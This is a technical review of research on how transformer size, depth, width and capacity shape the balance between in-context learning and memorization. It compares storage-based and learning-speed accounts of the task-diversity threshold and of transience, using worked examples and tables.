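# How Model Size Affects the Balance Between In-Context Learning and Memorization

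## Learning from the prompt, memorized answers, and what model size means

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can draw on two sources when it makes a prediction: the prompt (the text or other input a user supplies) and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training and then fixed). If a user lists a few words of an invented language with their translations and then asks for one of them, the model can only get the answer from the prompt. The answer has to come from the weights when a user simply asks for the capital of France. Often either source would work, and training determines which one the model comes to rely on. Model size affects the outcome, though researchers disagree about how and why.

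Much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, where the experimenter controls exactly what the weights could have stored and what information is in the prompt.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer turns each item of its input (a word, part of a word, an image) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and its length the embedding dimension or width. Two kinds of block read from the residual stream and write to it. An attention block compares the vector at one position with those at other positions and brings in information from the ones that match. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time, processing what attention has brought there. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a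 probability for each possible next item.

Only attention moves information between positions, so any use of the prompt depends on it. One much-studied attention circuit, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it. Facts seem to be stored mostly in the MLP blocks, though attention weights can store them too.

### Telling the two sources apart

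In-context learning (ICL) means using information in the prompt to solve a task, without changing the weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) still defines it in essentially the terms introduced with GPT-3 in 2020. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from facts or item-label pairs stored in the weights during training.

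*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that most later work adapts. The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn 20 times. Each character kept the same numerical label throughout training. A prompt contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. In some prompts, the query's character had already appeared three times with its label. The network could then match the query to one of those images and copy the label, or recall the label it had learned over many earlier prompts. Both methods give the right answer, so training accuracy can't be used to tell which one the network used.

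A prompt that contradicts the training data can show whether a model is using the prompt or a memorized answer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) swapped labels in the prompt in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The prompt shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is another drawing of X. The model answers 25 if it uses the labels in the prompt and 24 if it uses the ones stored in its weights.

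More often, researchers run two separate tests, both from Chan and colleagues. The ICL test uses characters that never occurred in training. The prompt shows four drawings of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the two characters at random for that prompt alone, so the weights can't contain the answer. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. The IWL test uses characters and labels from training, but the prompt contains no example of the queried character, so the model can't copy the answer from the prompt. With about 1,600 labels to choose from, guessing almost always fails.

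The two scores are not on the same scale, and a low IWL score is weak evidence that the weights hold nothing. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on prompts that contained a match, then tested IWL on a kind of prompt absent from training. Accuracy on that test rose very slowly, even though training accuracy was 100%.

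Late in training, the networks in the 2025 label-swapping experiment gave the trained label, 24 in the example, yet they barely beat chance on the IWL test. They had learned a hybrid strategy that used stored associations to pick the right label from among those in the prompt, so they failed when the prompt didn't contain that label. These networks had no MLP blocks, and the analysis traced the associations to attention heads. The clean split between ICL and IWL is thus an idealization. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes it. The in-weight predictor g receives only the query, while the in-context predictor h outputs a weighted mix of the labels in the prompt, plus a small constant. The whole model computes αg + (1 − α)h, where α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input.

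### Two meanings of "memorized"

The word "memorization" covers two different abilities in this literature, and only one of them ignores the prompt.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, observed both memorization and learning from the prompt in one experiment. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by applying a different random linear transformation to the images and a different shuffle to the labels. A transformer trained on few tasks did well on those tasks from the first image, and further examples in the prompt didn't help because it had memorized the answers. With more training tasks, accuracy rose over the course of the prompt, but only on tasks in the training data, because the model was using the examples to identify which stored task it had been given. Once there were about 8,000 training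 tasks, accuracy also rose over the prompt on new tasks, including some built from pictures of clothing.

A model can "memorize" by recalling one item's label without help, or by using the prompt to identify one of its stored tasks. The second ability counts as in-context learning (ICL) under the broad definition above, but some papers use the term only for handling new tasks, so its meaning varies between papers.

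A task here is one rule that generates a training sequence. Researchers call the number of distinct tasks in the training data the task diversity, M (K or D in many papers). The kind of task varies by paper. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses Markov chains, each a table giving the probability of each next symbol after the current one. The network can count transitions in the prompt, or it can identify which of the M chains produced the prompt and look up the stored table. Identification works with a shorter prompt, but the weights must hold all M tables. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) counts single item-label pairs instead. The two meanings of memorization coincide there, because the query alone identifies the pair.

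### Two ideal predictors and an urn

To judge which strategy a network follows, researchers compare it with two ideal predictors, each of which makes the best possible predictions under its own assumption. The memorizing predictor assumes that only the M training tasks can occur, while the generalizing predictor assumes that any task from the distribution they were drawn from can occur. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with urns of coloured balls, and a small case can be worked out by hand.

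Say training contained two urns, equally often. Urn A is three-quarters red and urn B one-quarter red; the remaining balls are blue. The prompt shows three draws, with replacement, all red. Urn A produces this with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64 and urn B with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, so the odds are 27 to 1 for A. The memorizing predictor weights the two urns accordingly:

P(next ball red) = (27/28)(3/4) + (1/28)(1/4) ≈ 0.73

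The generalizing predictor treats every mixture of red and blue as equally likely beforehand. After r red balls in n draws, its answer is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives 4/5 = 0.80. (With more colours, the 2 becomes the number of colours.)

If the balls came from urn A, the true probability is 0.75 and the memorizing predictor is closer. But if they came from a new urn that holds only red balls, the generalizing predictor reaches 31/32, or about 0.97, after thirty red draws, while the memorizing predictor stays at 0.75, the proportion in its reddest stored urn. With a thousand training urns, the memorizing predictor must store a thousand compositions, while the generalizing rule stays the same length. Storing them also helps less, because the two predictors nearly agree when a thousand urns are spread over all mixtures.

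Linear regression, where a task is one vector of coefficients, has the same pair of memorizing and generalizing predictors. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) shows that the memorizing predictor averages the M stored vectors, weighting each by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's summed squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits a new vector from the prompt alone. Real networks often fall between the two. Wurgaft and colleagues measure how far a network's outputs are from those of each predictor, then place the network on a scale from 0 (identical to the generalizing predictor) to 1 (identical to the memorizing one).

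### Threshold and transience

Training on more tasks moves a network from the memorizing end of this scale towards the generalizing end. The task diversity threshold, M*, is the number of training tasks above which the model handles unseen tasks as well as stored ones. Raventós and colleagues locate it by holding the number of tasks fixed and adding training data. More data brings the network closer to the memorizing predictor below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. For a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128, the threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, roughly 16,000 to 33,000. This figure is specific to that set-up and changes when the network gains layers or width.

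Training time, t, matters too. A network can acquire in-context learning and then lose it, which researchers call transience. During training, accuracy on the ICL test starts at chance, rises to a peak, and then slowly falls back over a much longer period. Meanwhile, accuracy on the IWL test rises slowly. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so the decline in in-context learning can't be detected from the loss alone. Singh and colleagues, who in 2023 first followed the curve over very long runs, describe it by the height of the peak, when the peak occurs, and the slope of the decline. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues found the same rise and decline.

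In the urn, regression and Markov chain experiments, transience is subtler. The network keeps using the prompt, but it gradually shifts from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one and loses its ability to handle unseen tasks.

### What "size" can mean

The experiments vary at least five quantities, so a claim that larger models memorize more, or keep in-context learning for longer, is ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity increased.

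| Quantity | What it counts | Work that varies it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | All the adjustable numbers in the network | Kirsch and colleagues |
| Depth | Layers | Raventós and colleagues; Singh and colleagues in 2023 |
| Embedding width | Length of the residual-stream vector | Raventós and colleagues; Singh and colleagues in 2023 |
| MLP width | Hidden units in each MLP block | Wurgaft and colleagues |
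| State size | Numbers that the network can carry forward from the prompt to its next prediction | Kirsch and colleagues |

Several of these usually grow together, though at different rates. In a standard design with L layers and width d, the parameter count outside the embedding table (the list of starting vectors for the input items) is about 12Ld². A network with 12 layers and a width of 64 has about 600,000 such parameters. Doubling the depth doubles the number, and doubling the width quadruples it. Depth can also increase without adding parameters. Kapl and colleagues train "looped" transformers that run the same four layers three times, which gives the depth of a 12-layer network with the layer parameters of a 4-layer one. State size is even less tied to parameter count, because a transformer's attention can use every earlier position, so its state grows with the context length, n,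 even when no parameter changes.

Capacity, the amount that a network can store in its weights, depends on size but is not one of these quantities. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define it as the largest amount of information about a dataset, in bits, that training can put into the model. They trained transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and enlarged the dataset until the stored total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found roughly 0.8 bits per parameter.

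Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether a fixed rate per parameter is the right way to describe capacity. They measure capacity as the largest set of facts that a network reproduces without error. They searched training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies and found that capacity grew exponentially with the width of a one-layer network. Adding layers at a fixed width increased capacity less than proportionally. The exponential result concerns width and does not show that total parameters can stay that small, because the embedding table grew with the number of facts. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any argument that calculates how many tasks a model can store by multiplying its parameter count by 3.6.

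Researchers have proposed five accounts of how size matters, and each answers a different question:

- Storage: do the weights have room for all M tasks?
- Speed: which strategy does training reach first?
- Complexity: how much better must a complicated solution fit the data before training favours it over a simple one?
- Competition: can one network hold both strategies at once?
- Working memory: how much of what the prompt contains can reach the prediction?

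## The storage view: models generalize when they cannot memorize

The storage view assumes that a network's weights can store only a limited amount. When only the M training tasks can occur, no other predictor has a lower expected loss than the memorizing predictor, so training should push a network towards memorizing as long as the weights have room for all M tasks. The generalizing predictor does worse on the training tasks, but it takes up the same space however many there are. A network should therefore learn it only when the tasks no longer fit.

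If the storage view is right, the task diversity threshold M* is roughly the network's capacity divided by the number of bits needed to store one task. A larger network then needs more training tasks before it generalizes, so it may memorize a set of tasks from which a smaller network would learn the general method. This is an odd prediction, since in-context learning became well known in 2020 because larger versions of GPT-3 were better at it.

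### Fitting more and more tasks

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues measured how many tasks a plain MLP could fit, using the transformed and relabelled digits described earlier. The MLP had to label each transformed image without any labelled examples in its input, so it could succeed only by storing something about every task. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size, in line with a 2016 finding by Collins and colleagues that networks of various designs store a constant number of bits per parameter.

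A transformer that saw labelled images from the same task before the query was not bound by this limit. Once it was large enough and trained on enough tasks, it could fit a seemingly unlimited number of them. This is the switch described earlier, in which the model starts learning new tasks from the prompt, and it required at least 2¹³ = 8,192 training tasks. The MLPs did not generalize to new tasks at any size.

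The need for many tasks fits the storage view well. The need for a large network does not, because the smallest networks run out of room first and so should be the first to generalize. The view therefore needs a lower limit on size as well: a network must be big enough to carry out the general method before a shortage of storage can push it there. (Kirsch and colleagues trace much of this requirement to state size, a matter for the working-memory view.)

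To study the transition, they also trained a transformer of width 64 from 32 random starts at each of several task counts. Almost every run ended in one of two clusters, memorizing or generalizing. Within the memorizing cluster, the final training loss rose with the number of tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs began to find a generalizing solution with a lower training loss, and with many more tasks all of them did. The ideal memorizing predictor would have had an even lower loss, but apparently a network of this size couldn't reach it, as the storage argument requires.

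Near the transition, however, networks of the same size trained on the same number of tasks ended in different clusters, so capacity alone can't have determined the outcome of each run. Batch size, the number of training sequences averaged in each update, also mattered, even though it doesn't change a network's capacity. In runs of 50,000 steps, generalization appeared only with large enough batches, and with too many tasks the network was still on an early plateau when training stopped.

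### The threshold in linear regression

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues ran the most precise test of the storage view. Each task was a vector w of eight coefficients. They drew M vectors once, from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate, and used only those in training. For each training sequence, they picked one vector and generated up to 16 examples by the rule y = w·x + noise, with fresh inputs x and a noise variance σ² of 0.25. The transformer had to predict each y from x and the earlier pairs.

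Both ideal predictors estimate w from the prompt and multiply the estimate by the new x. The memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), uses the weighted average of training vectors described earlier. In full, it is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th training vector and Eᵢ its summed squared error so far. Before the first example, all the pᵢ are equal and the estimate is simply the average training vector. For ridge regression, the estimate is

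ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. The first formula needs 8M stored numbers, and the second only the noise variance.

The threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks given earlier is for the network Raventós and colleagues call "base", which has 8 layers and a width of 128. Up to about 2⁶ = 64 tasks, this network's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's on the training tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the memorizing predictor on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorizing predictor's. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size.

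A small network, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a lower threshold, as it should if the storage view is right. Raventós and colleagues then varied width, depth and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

| Network | Change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks |
| Small | None | 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks |
| Small | Greater width | Rises |
| Small | More layers | Rises |
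| Base | Greater width | No visible change |
| Base | Stronger weight decay | Falls |

Most of this agrees with the storage view. Extra width or depth gives the small network more room, and weight decay plausibly leaves the base network with less. A network with less capacity needs fewer tasks before it generalizes, but it also generalizes less well. The small network was less accurate overall than the base one, and stronger weight decay left the base network's predictions further from ridge regression even above the threshold.

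Lack of training time doesn't easily explain the small network's threshold, which stayed put when Raventós and colleagues gave it eight times the data. (Whether generalization above the threshold lasts under still longer training is in dispute, and a later section takes that up.)

In *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning* (2024), Ottlik, Ri and colleagues found that transformers with sufficiently restricted capacity shifted from the best predictor for the training tasks to one suited to tasks outside the training distribution. They attribute the shift to the restricted network's inability to memorize the training tasks fully. The experiment is good evidence that capacity matters, but weaker evidence for that explanation, because shrinking a network can also change how fast it memorizes.

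### How much a parameter holds

To quantify the storage view, we need to know how much a parameter can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people, with mostly random attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of widths, depths and data sizes, and even networks without MLP blocks came close.

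That figure assumes each fact occurs about 1,000 times in training. With 100 occurrences, the estimate fell to 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact occurred 100 times, the capacity left for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. "Capacity" here means how much a particular training run stores in the weights, which can be far less than the weights could hold.

Morris and colleagues, who got the higher figure of 3.6 bits from random strings, also trained networks on ordinary web text, and the results looked much like what the storage view predicts. With large datasets, loss on new text began to fall only once the data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest this may be because a network with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, and so picks up general patterns. However, they measured generalization to new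 text, not the ability to learn a new task from a prompt.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The estimate of 0.8 bits mentioned earlier is well below this range, and the results of Basareh and colleagues cast doubt on any fixed rate.

### A rough calculation

Suppose each parameter holds 2 bits and each task takes 64 bits to store, 8 for each of its eight coordinates. If a network has 12 × layers × width² parameters, the base network has 12 × 8 × 128² = 1,572,864, which hold about 3.1 million bits, enough for 49,152 tasks. The small network has 12 × 4 × 64² = 196,608 parameters, enough for 6,144 tasks.

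The measured thresholds are 16,384 to 32,768 tasks for the base network and 2,048 to 4,096 for the small one, both between one-third and two-thirds of this raw storage. That seems about right, since the network also needs parameters to compare the prompt with the stored vectors. Training also provided ample repetition. In the standard run of 128 million sequences, each of 16,384 tasks occurred about 7,800 times, though each sequence gives only a noisy view of its task's vector.

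The agreement depends heavily on the assumed 8 bits per coordinate, which have no firm basis. With b bits per coordinate, even an ideal code leaves an average squared error of about 2⁻²ᵇ in each coordinate, which adds about 8 × 2⁻²ᵇ to the squared error of a prediction. At 4 bits this is 0.03, which is small compared with the noise variance of 0.25 that no predictor can remove, so 4 bits would be nearly enough. The base network would then have room for 98,304 tasks, and its threshold would be between one-sixth and one-third of that capacity.

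The rate per parameter matters as much. At 0.8 bits per parameter, and again with 8 bits per coordinate, the base network holds just under 20,000 tasks, which is within the measured range. Morris and colleagues measured language models with the same depths and widths as these two networks and found capacities of 7.23 million and 1.34 million bits. These capacities are somewhat high for regression networks, because they include an embedding table for 2,048 tokens that a regression network doesn't need. Using them, the thresholds are roughly 15–29% of storage for the base network and 10–20% for the small one. With this much freedom in the assumptions, a threshold somewhere below full storage was nearly guaranteed.

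The ratio between the two networks' thresholds is better evidence because the assumed constants cancel out. The base network has exactly eight times as many parameters as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But each threshold is known only to within a factor of two, so the true ratio could be anything from 4 to 16. The comparison also covers only two networks.

### Room to spare

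Widening the base network did not move the threshold. Doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, so a threshold set by storage should quadruple too, a change large enough to show up in these measurements. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity still affects the threshold in the small network but no longer does in the base network. They may well be right, but then something other than storage sets the base network's threshold.

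Their experiments on the number of dimensions support the same conclusion. These used a still larger network, with 12 layers and a width of 256, and raised the noise along with the dimension to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. A task with twice as many coordinates takes twice as many bits to store, so half as many tasks should fit. The table uses the same assumptions as before, 2 bits per parameter and 8 bits per coordinate.

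| Dimensions | Tasks that fit | Measured threshold | Share of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 294,912 | About 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 6% |
| 16 | 147,456 | About 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 22% |
| 32 | 73,728 | About 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 89% |

The threshold doubled each time the storage estimate halved. No choice of constants can repair this, because different constants would rescale the whole second column and leave its direction unchanged. The first row is also telling by itself. This network has six times as many parameters as the base network, yet its threshold for eight-dimensional tasks is about the same or slightly lower. (It also trained with a lower learning rate, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

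A defender of the storage view could reply that the memorizing predictor moves further away from ridge regression in more dimensions, so memorizing a given number of tasks reduces loss more, and training may keep a network memorizing for longer. This is plausible, but it would mean that the threshold depends on how much memorizing reduces loss as well as on whether the tasks fit, and the complexity view is built on that trade-off.

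### What an overfull network would do

Limited capacity explains why a network fails to memorize, but not why it then learns ridge regression. The network could instead store half of the tasks exactly and do badly on the rest, merge similar tasks, or keep an approximate version of every vector. Any of these might come closer to the memorizing predictor than ridge regression does.

Raventós and colleagues tested the last possibility. They replaced each stored vector in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of possible vectors centred on it, and chose the cloud size that gave the best predictions on new tasks. From 2¹³ tasks onward, the transformer did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor, even with the blur tuned for them. Since 2¹³ tasks is below the base network's threshold, the network had a better method than imprecise recall before it reached the point where more data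 brings it closer to ridge regression. The test covers only one kind of imperfect storage, with the same blur in every direction and for every task, and does not rule out that a network drops some tasks altogether.

However, partial storage of that kind is hard to reconcile with what happens above the threshold. A network with room for 16,000 tasks that trains on 33,000 could still lower its loss by storing some of them, and longer training should help it do so. Instead, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

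Raventós and colleagues also took small networks trained on M tasks and averaged their weights with those of networks that received a new task in every sequence and so had no fixed set to memorize. They then measured the training loss of the averaged network. If two networks have found unrelated solutions, their average usually performs much worse than either. The loss rose a lot when M was below 2¹³ and hardly at all when it was above. So with enough tasks, a network seems to find a solution close to the one it would have found with unlimited tasks, rather than a cut-down form of memorization.

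### A transition without a store

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, tried to explain the regression results mathematically. They replaced the transformer with linear attention, a single attention step without the usual normalization or an MLP, which let them calculate the error after training when the number of dimensions, D, is very large. They then compared the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. A large gap means that the network relies on the particular tasks it trained on.

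With long prompts and plentiful training data, the gap is proportional to 1 − M/D when the number of tasks M is below the number of dimensions D, and zero when M is above D, with a sharp transition at M = D. With shorter prompts, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to D/M once M is large. The memorizing predictor improves on new tasks far more slowly and needs a number of tasks that grows exponentially with D.

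The simplified network can change sharply from memorizing to generalizing without running out of storage. It has about D² adjustable numbers, as many as there are in D tasks with D coordinates each, but it can't store a list of tasks and look up the one that fits, because it only applies one learned matrix to a fixed summary of the prompt. The matrix can learn the directions in which the training vectors vary. Fewer than D vectors leave some directions uncovered, and the network can't learn how to handle a new task that points along one of them. Lu and colleagues explain the scale of the transition in similar terms, as the number of tasks needed to estimate the spread of the whole distribution.

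The theory also explains why the number of tasks required should rise in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it did for Raventós and colleagues, but not why their thresholds were so high. In eight dimensions the theory would put the transition at 8 tasks, whereas theirs came at 16,000 or more, though the two groups define the transition differently. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small nonlinear transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions and found a similar transition at slightly fewer tasks than dimensions. They suggest that the more powerful architecture needs fewer tasks to generalize, whereas on the storage view it should need more.

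### Room and repetition

Adding tasks to a fixed amount of training data also leaves less data for each task, and most of these experiments change both at once. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects by training on a mix of common and rare tasks. In one series, a growing number of rare tasks shared a fixed portion of the data, and a network of width 128 eventually moved away from the memorizing predictor. In a second series, each rare task kept a fixed share of its own, and the network stayed with the memorizing predictor at every number of tasks the design allowed. Capacity also shifted the transition. But at least at this width, the transition in the first series came from a shortage of data per task, because the network had room for all the tasks in the second. The shares can't add up to more than the whole, which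 limited the number of tasks in the second series, and a larger number might still have exceeded the network's capacity.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares networks' estimated capacity with how they generalize outside in-context learning. The networks learned division modulo a prime number from half of all possible problems. Under the storage view, a network with room for the whole training set should memorize it first and generalize later, if at all. Yet networks with estimated capacities well above the size of the training set generalized without that delay. This result is weaker evidence against the storage view than it may seem, because a network that learns the rule for division also fits the training data perfectly. Memorizing therefore doesn't give the network a lower loss than learning the rule, unlike in the regression experiments, where memorizing does have an advantage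 in loss.

It does show that having room to memorize is not enough to make a network memorize first. How quickly training reaches each solution also matters. Nguyen and Reddy base a rival account of the task diversity threshold on this difference in speed, in which the circuits that memorize and the circuits that generalize develop largely independently.

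## The speed view: the strategy learned first wins

Nguyen and Reddy published a mathematical theory of this difference in speed in December 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In their account, memorizing takes longer when there are more item-label pairs, while learning to copy a label from the prompt takes the same time regardless of their number. The task diversity threshold M* is the number of pairs at which the two times are equal.

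### One label, two routes

Their task simplifies the Omniglot experiment described earlier. Before training, they generate M items, each a random vector with 63 coordinates and a random label, +1 or −1. Each prompt contains n = 100 of these labelled items, picked at random, followed by a query that repeats one of them without its label. As in the Omniglot experiment, the network can copy the matching label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

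The network is a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP with 512 hidden units per layer. It memorized and never learned to copy with far fewer than 10,000 pairs, but with far more it always learned to copy and showed no in-weights learning. Copying appeared suddenly, with accuracy on the ICL test staying at chance for a long time before jumping to nearly 100%.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy analyse a simpler "minimal model" whose output is a sum of two terms:

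z = z_MLP + z_attention

The model gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The MLP term depends only on the query, so it can only memorize. The attention term depends on the prompt and can only copy. It has just two adjustable numbers: β sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w sets how strongly the labels that attention retrieves affect the output. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the matching item's share of the attention is approximately

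e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

With n = 100, the share is 1% at β = 0 and over 99% at β = 10.

Nguyen and Reddy assume the clean separation into two terms rather than deriving it from the transformer. They justify it by testing its predictions on the full network.

### How memorizing slows copying

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. If the MLP already answers a query correctly, that query contributes almost no loss, so the attention term learns almost nothing from it.

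Let c be the probability that the MLP on its own gives to the wrong label, averaged over all M pairs. It starts at about 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. Early in training, the attention term's two numbers change at the rates

dw/dt = (c/n)(e^β − aw)

dβ/dt = (c/n) w e^β

where a is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP. Both rates are proportional to c/n, so copying develops slowly when the prompt is long or the MLP already knows most of the answers. A larger w also makes β grow faster and a larger β makes w grow faster, which is why a long plateau ends in a jump.

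While w is small, the term aw hardly matters. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives dw/dβ = 1/w, so w² = 2(β − β₀) if w starts at zero and β at β₀. Putting this into the second equation and integrating until β is large gives the moment of the jump. It comes when

2 ∫ c dt = √(2π) · n · e^(−β₀)

with the integral running from the start of training. The left side is the total learning signal that the attention term has received so far. The right side is the amount it needs, which depends only on the prompt length and the starting weights.

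If the MLP memorized nothing, c would stay at 1/2 and the left side would simply equal the training time. The time needed to acquire in-context learning would then be

t_ICL = √(2π) · n · e^(−β₀)

or about 2.5n when β₀ is near zero. (The theory's unit of time matches training steps only up to a constant factor.) In practice c falls, and the signal may run out before the jump. Nguyen and Reddy call its total over unlimited training the memorization time, t_mem. The network learns to copy only if t_ICL is less than t_mem. Below the threshold, longer training doesn't help, because there is almost no error left to learn from.

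The attention term slows the MLP in the same way, but only after the jump. Until then, it contributes so little to the output that the MLP memorizes as fast as it would alone. Once the attention term answers nearly every training query, memorization slows by a factor of roughly e^(−w).

No existing theory gave the memorization time, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training MLPs alone on different numbers of pairs. It grew in proportion to M^0.7, so ten times as many pairs took about five times as long. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

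M* ∝ n^(1/0.7) · e^(−β₀/0.7)

Since 1/0.7 is about 1.43, doubling the length of the prompt should multiply the threshold by about 2.7.

### Testing for a storage limit

The memorization time also gives a test of the storage view. If the MLP has no room for all M pairs, c levels off above zero and the integral grows without limit. The network then always learns to copy eventually, and storage sets the threshold. If the MLP has room and c falls fast enough, the integral is finite, and the result depends on which strategy the network learns first.

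The integral was finite for every dataset that Nguyen and Reddy tried, from 500 to 50,000 pairs. Yet the full transformer generalized above about 10,000 pairs. If a shortage of storage caused the transition, it should have happened only with a much larger dataset, or not at all.

However, they report near-perfect memorization only up to 10,000 pairs, right at the threshold. For larger sets, the conclusion depends on how quickly the error was falling when the runs ended. A rough capacity estimate still supports the conclusion. The MLP contains at least one 512 × 512 matrix, which has 262,144 weights. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the lowest of the capacity estimates given earlier, these weights can hold about 210,000 bits, while 50,000 two-way labels take only 50,000 bits.

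This task favours the speed view because each label takes only one bit to store, whereas the earlier calculation for linear regression assumed 64 bits per task. So the experiment shows that the transition can occur without a shortage of storage, but it can't show that storage is unimportant when each task needs much more of it.

Skewed data, like a storage limit, can make the integral diverge. If a few pairs are very common and most are rare, the network keeps encountering pairs it hasn't memorized, so the attention term keeps receiving a signal. The theory therefore predicts that sufficiently skewed data favour in-context learning, as Chan and colleagues found in 2022.

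### Checks on the full transformer

The most impressive check is on prompt length. Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer with various values of n and M and located the threshold for each n. The threshold rose as n^1.41, close to the predicted n^1.43. The prediction uses a value of 0.7 that they had obtained from MLPs trained alone, without prompts, so the agreement is hard to attribute to curve-fitting. The storage view doesn't explain this rise, because a longer prompt doesn't change how many labels the MLP can hold.

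They also tested the acquisition time by generating new pairs at every training step, so there was nothing to memorize. The median time over about 100 random starts for each n rose linearly with n, as it also did in a two-layer transformer. Some runs took far longer than the median. The theory predicts this long tail because t_ICL depends exponentially on the starting value β₀.

This sensitivity also explains why identical networks can end up with different strategies. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 pairs, close to the threshold. Nearly all either learned to copy early or still had not when training ended after about 450,000 steps. On their account, the learning signal arrives quickly at first and then dwindles, so a network that needs slightly less than the total signal learns to copy fairly early, while one that needs slightly more never does. Kirsch and colleagues'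 transformers split in a similar way, which capacity alone could not explain.

The theory also predicts that some runs will settle on a worse solution if every prompt contains exactly 50 labels of each kind. When the labels are unbalanced, averaging them helps slightly. For example, if 55 of the 100 labels in a prompt are +1, the query's label is +1 with probability 55%, because the query repeats one of those items at random. This pushes w above zero and starts moving the attention term toward copying. With balanced labels, averaging no longer helps. In the experiment, balancing the labels raised the threshold greatly, and many runs with 31,336 pairs never learned to copy. The number of labels to store was unchanged, so this too is evidence that the threshold depends on how training proceeds.

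### Why copying can fade

In this model, transience requires a penalty on the attention term. After the jump, the loss is approximately

q e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of weight decay on w. The quantity q measures how much the MLP has left to memorize: it is the average of e^(−s), where s is the MLP's output in favour of the correct label. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The first term of the loss pushes w up and the second pushes it down, and they balance where w e^w = q/λ.

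Without weight decay, w keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and the model never loses copying, even if the MLP memorizes everything. Nguyen and Reddy set λ to 0.001 in their simulations of the minimal model. The table shows what the balance equation gives for this λ as memorization proceeds. The last column is the probability that the attention term alone assigns to the correct label of a new item.

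| q | w | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.003 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50% |

Copying fades only once q has fallen to about the size of λ. The MLP's outputs must grow large for q to fall that far, and a strong penalty on the MLP's weights would limit that growth, so the attention head needs the heavier penalty. The full one-layer transformer also lost in-context learning when Nguyen and Reddy regularized its attention head more heavily than its MLP. It lost in-context learning sooner when the penalty on attention was stronger, and a very strong penalty prevented copying from developing.

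Ordinary training doesn't usually single out attention in this way. In a larger network, one penalty on all the weights may slow copying and memorizing by different amounts, and Nguyen and Reddy concede that these effects are hard to separate.

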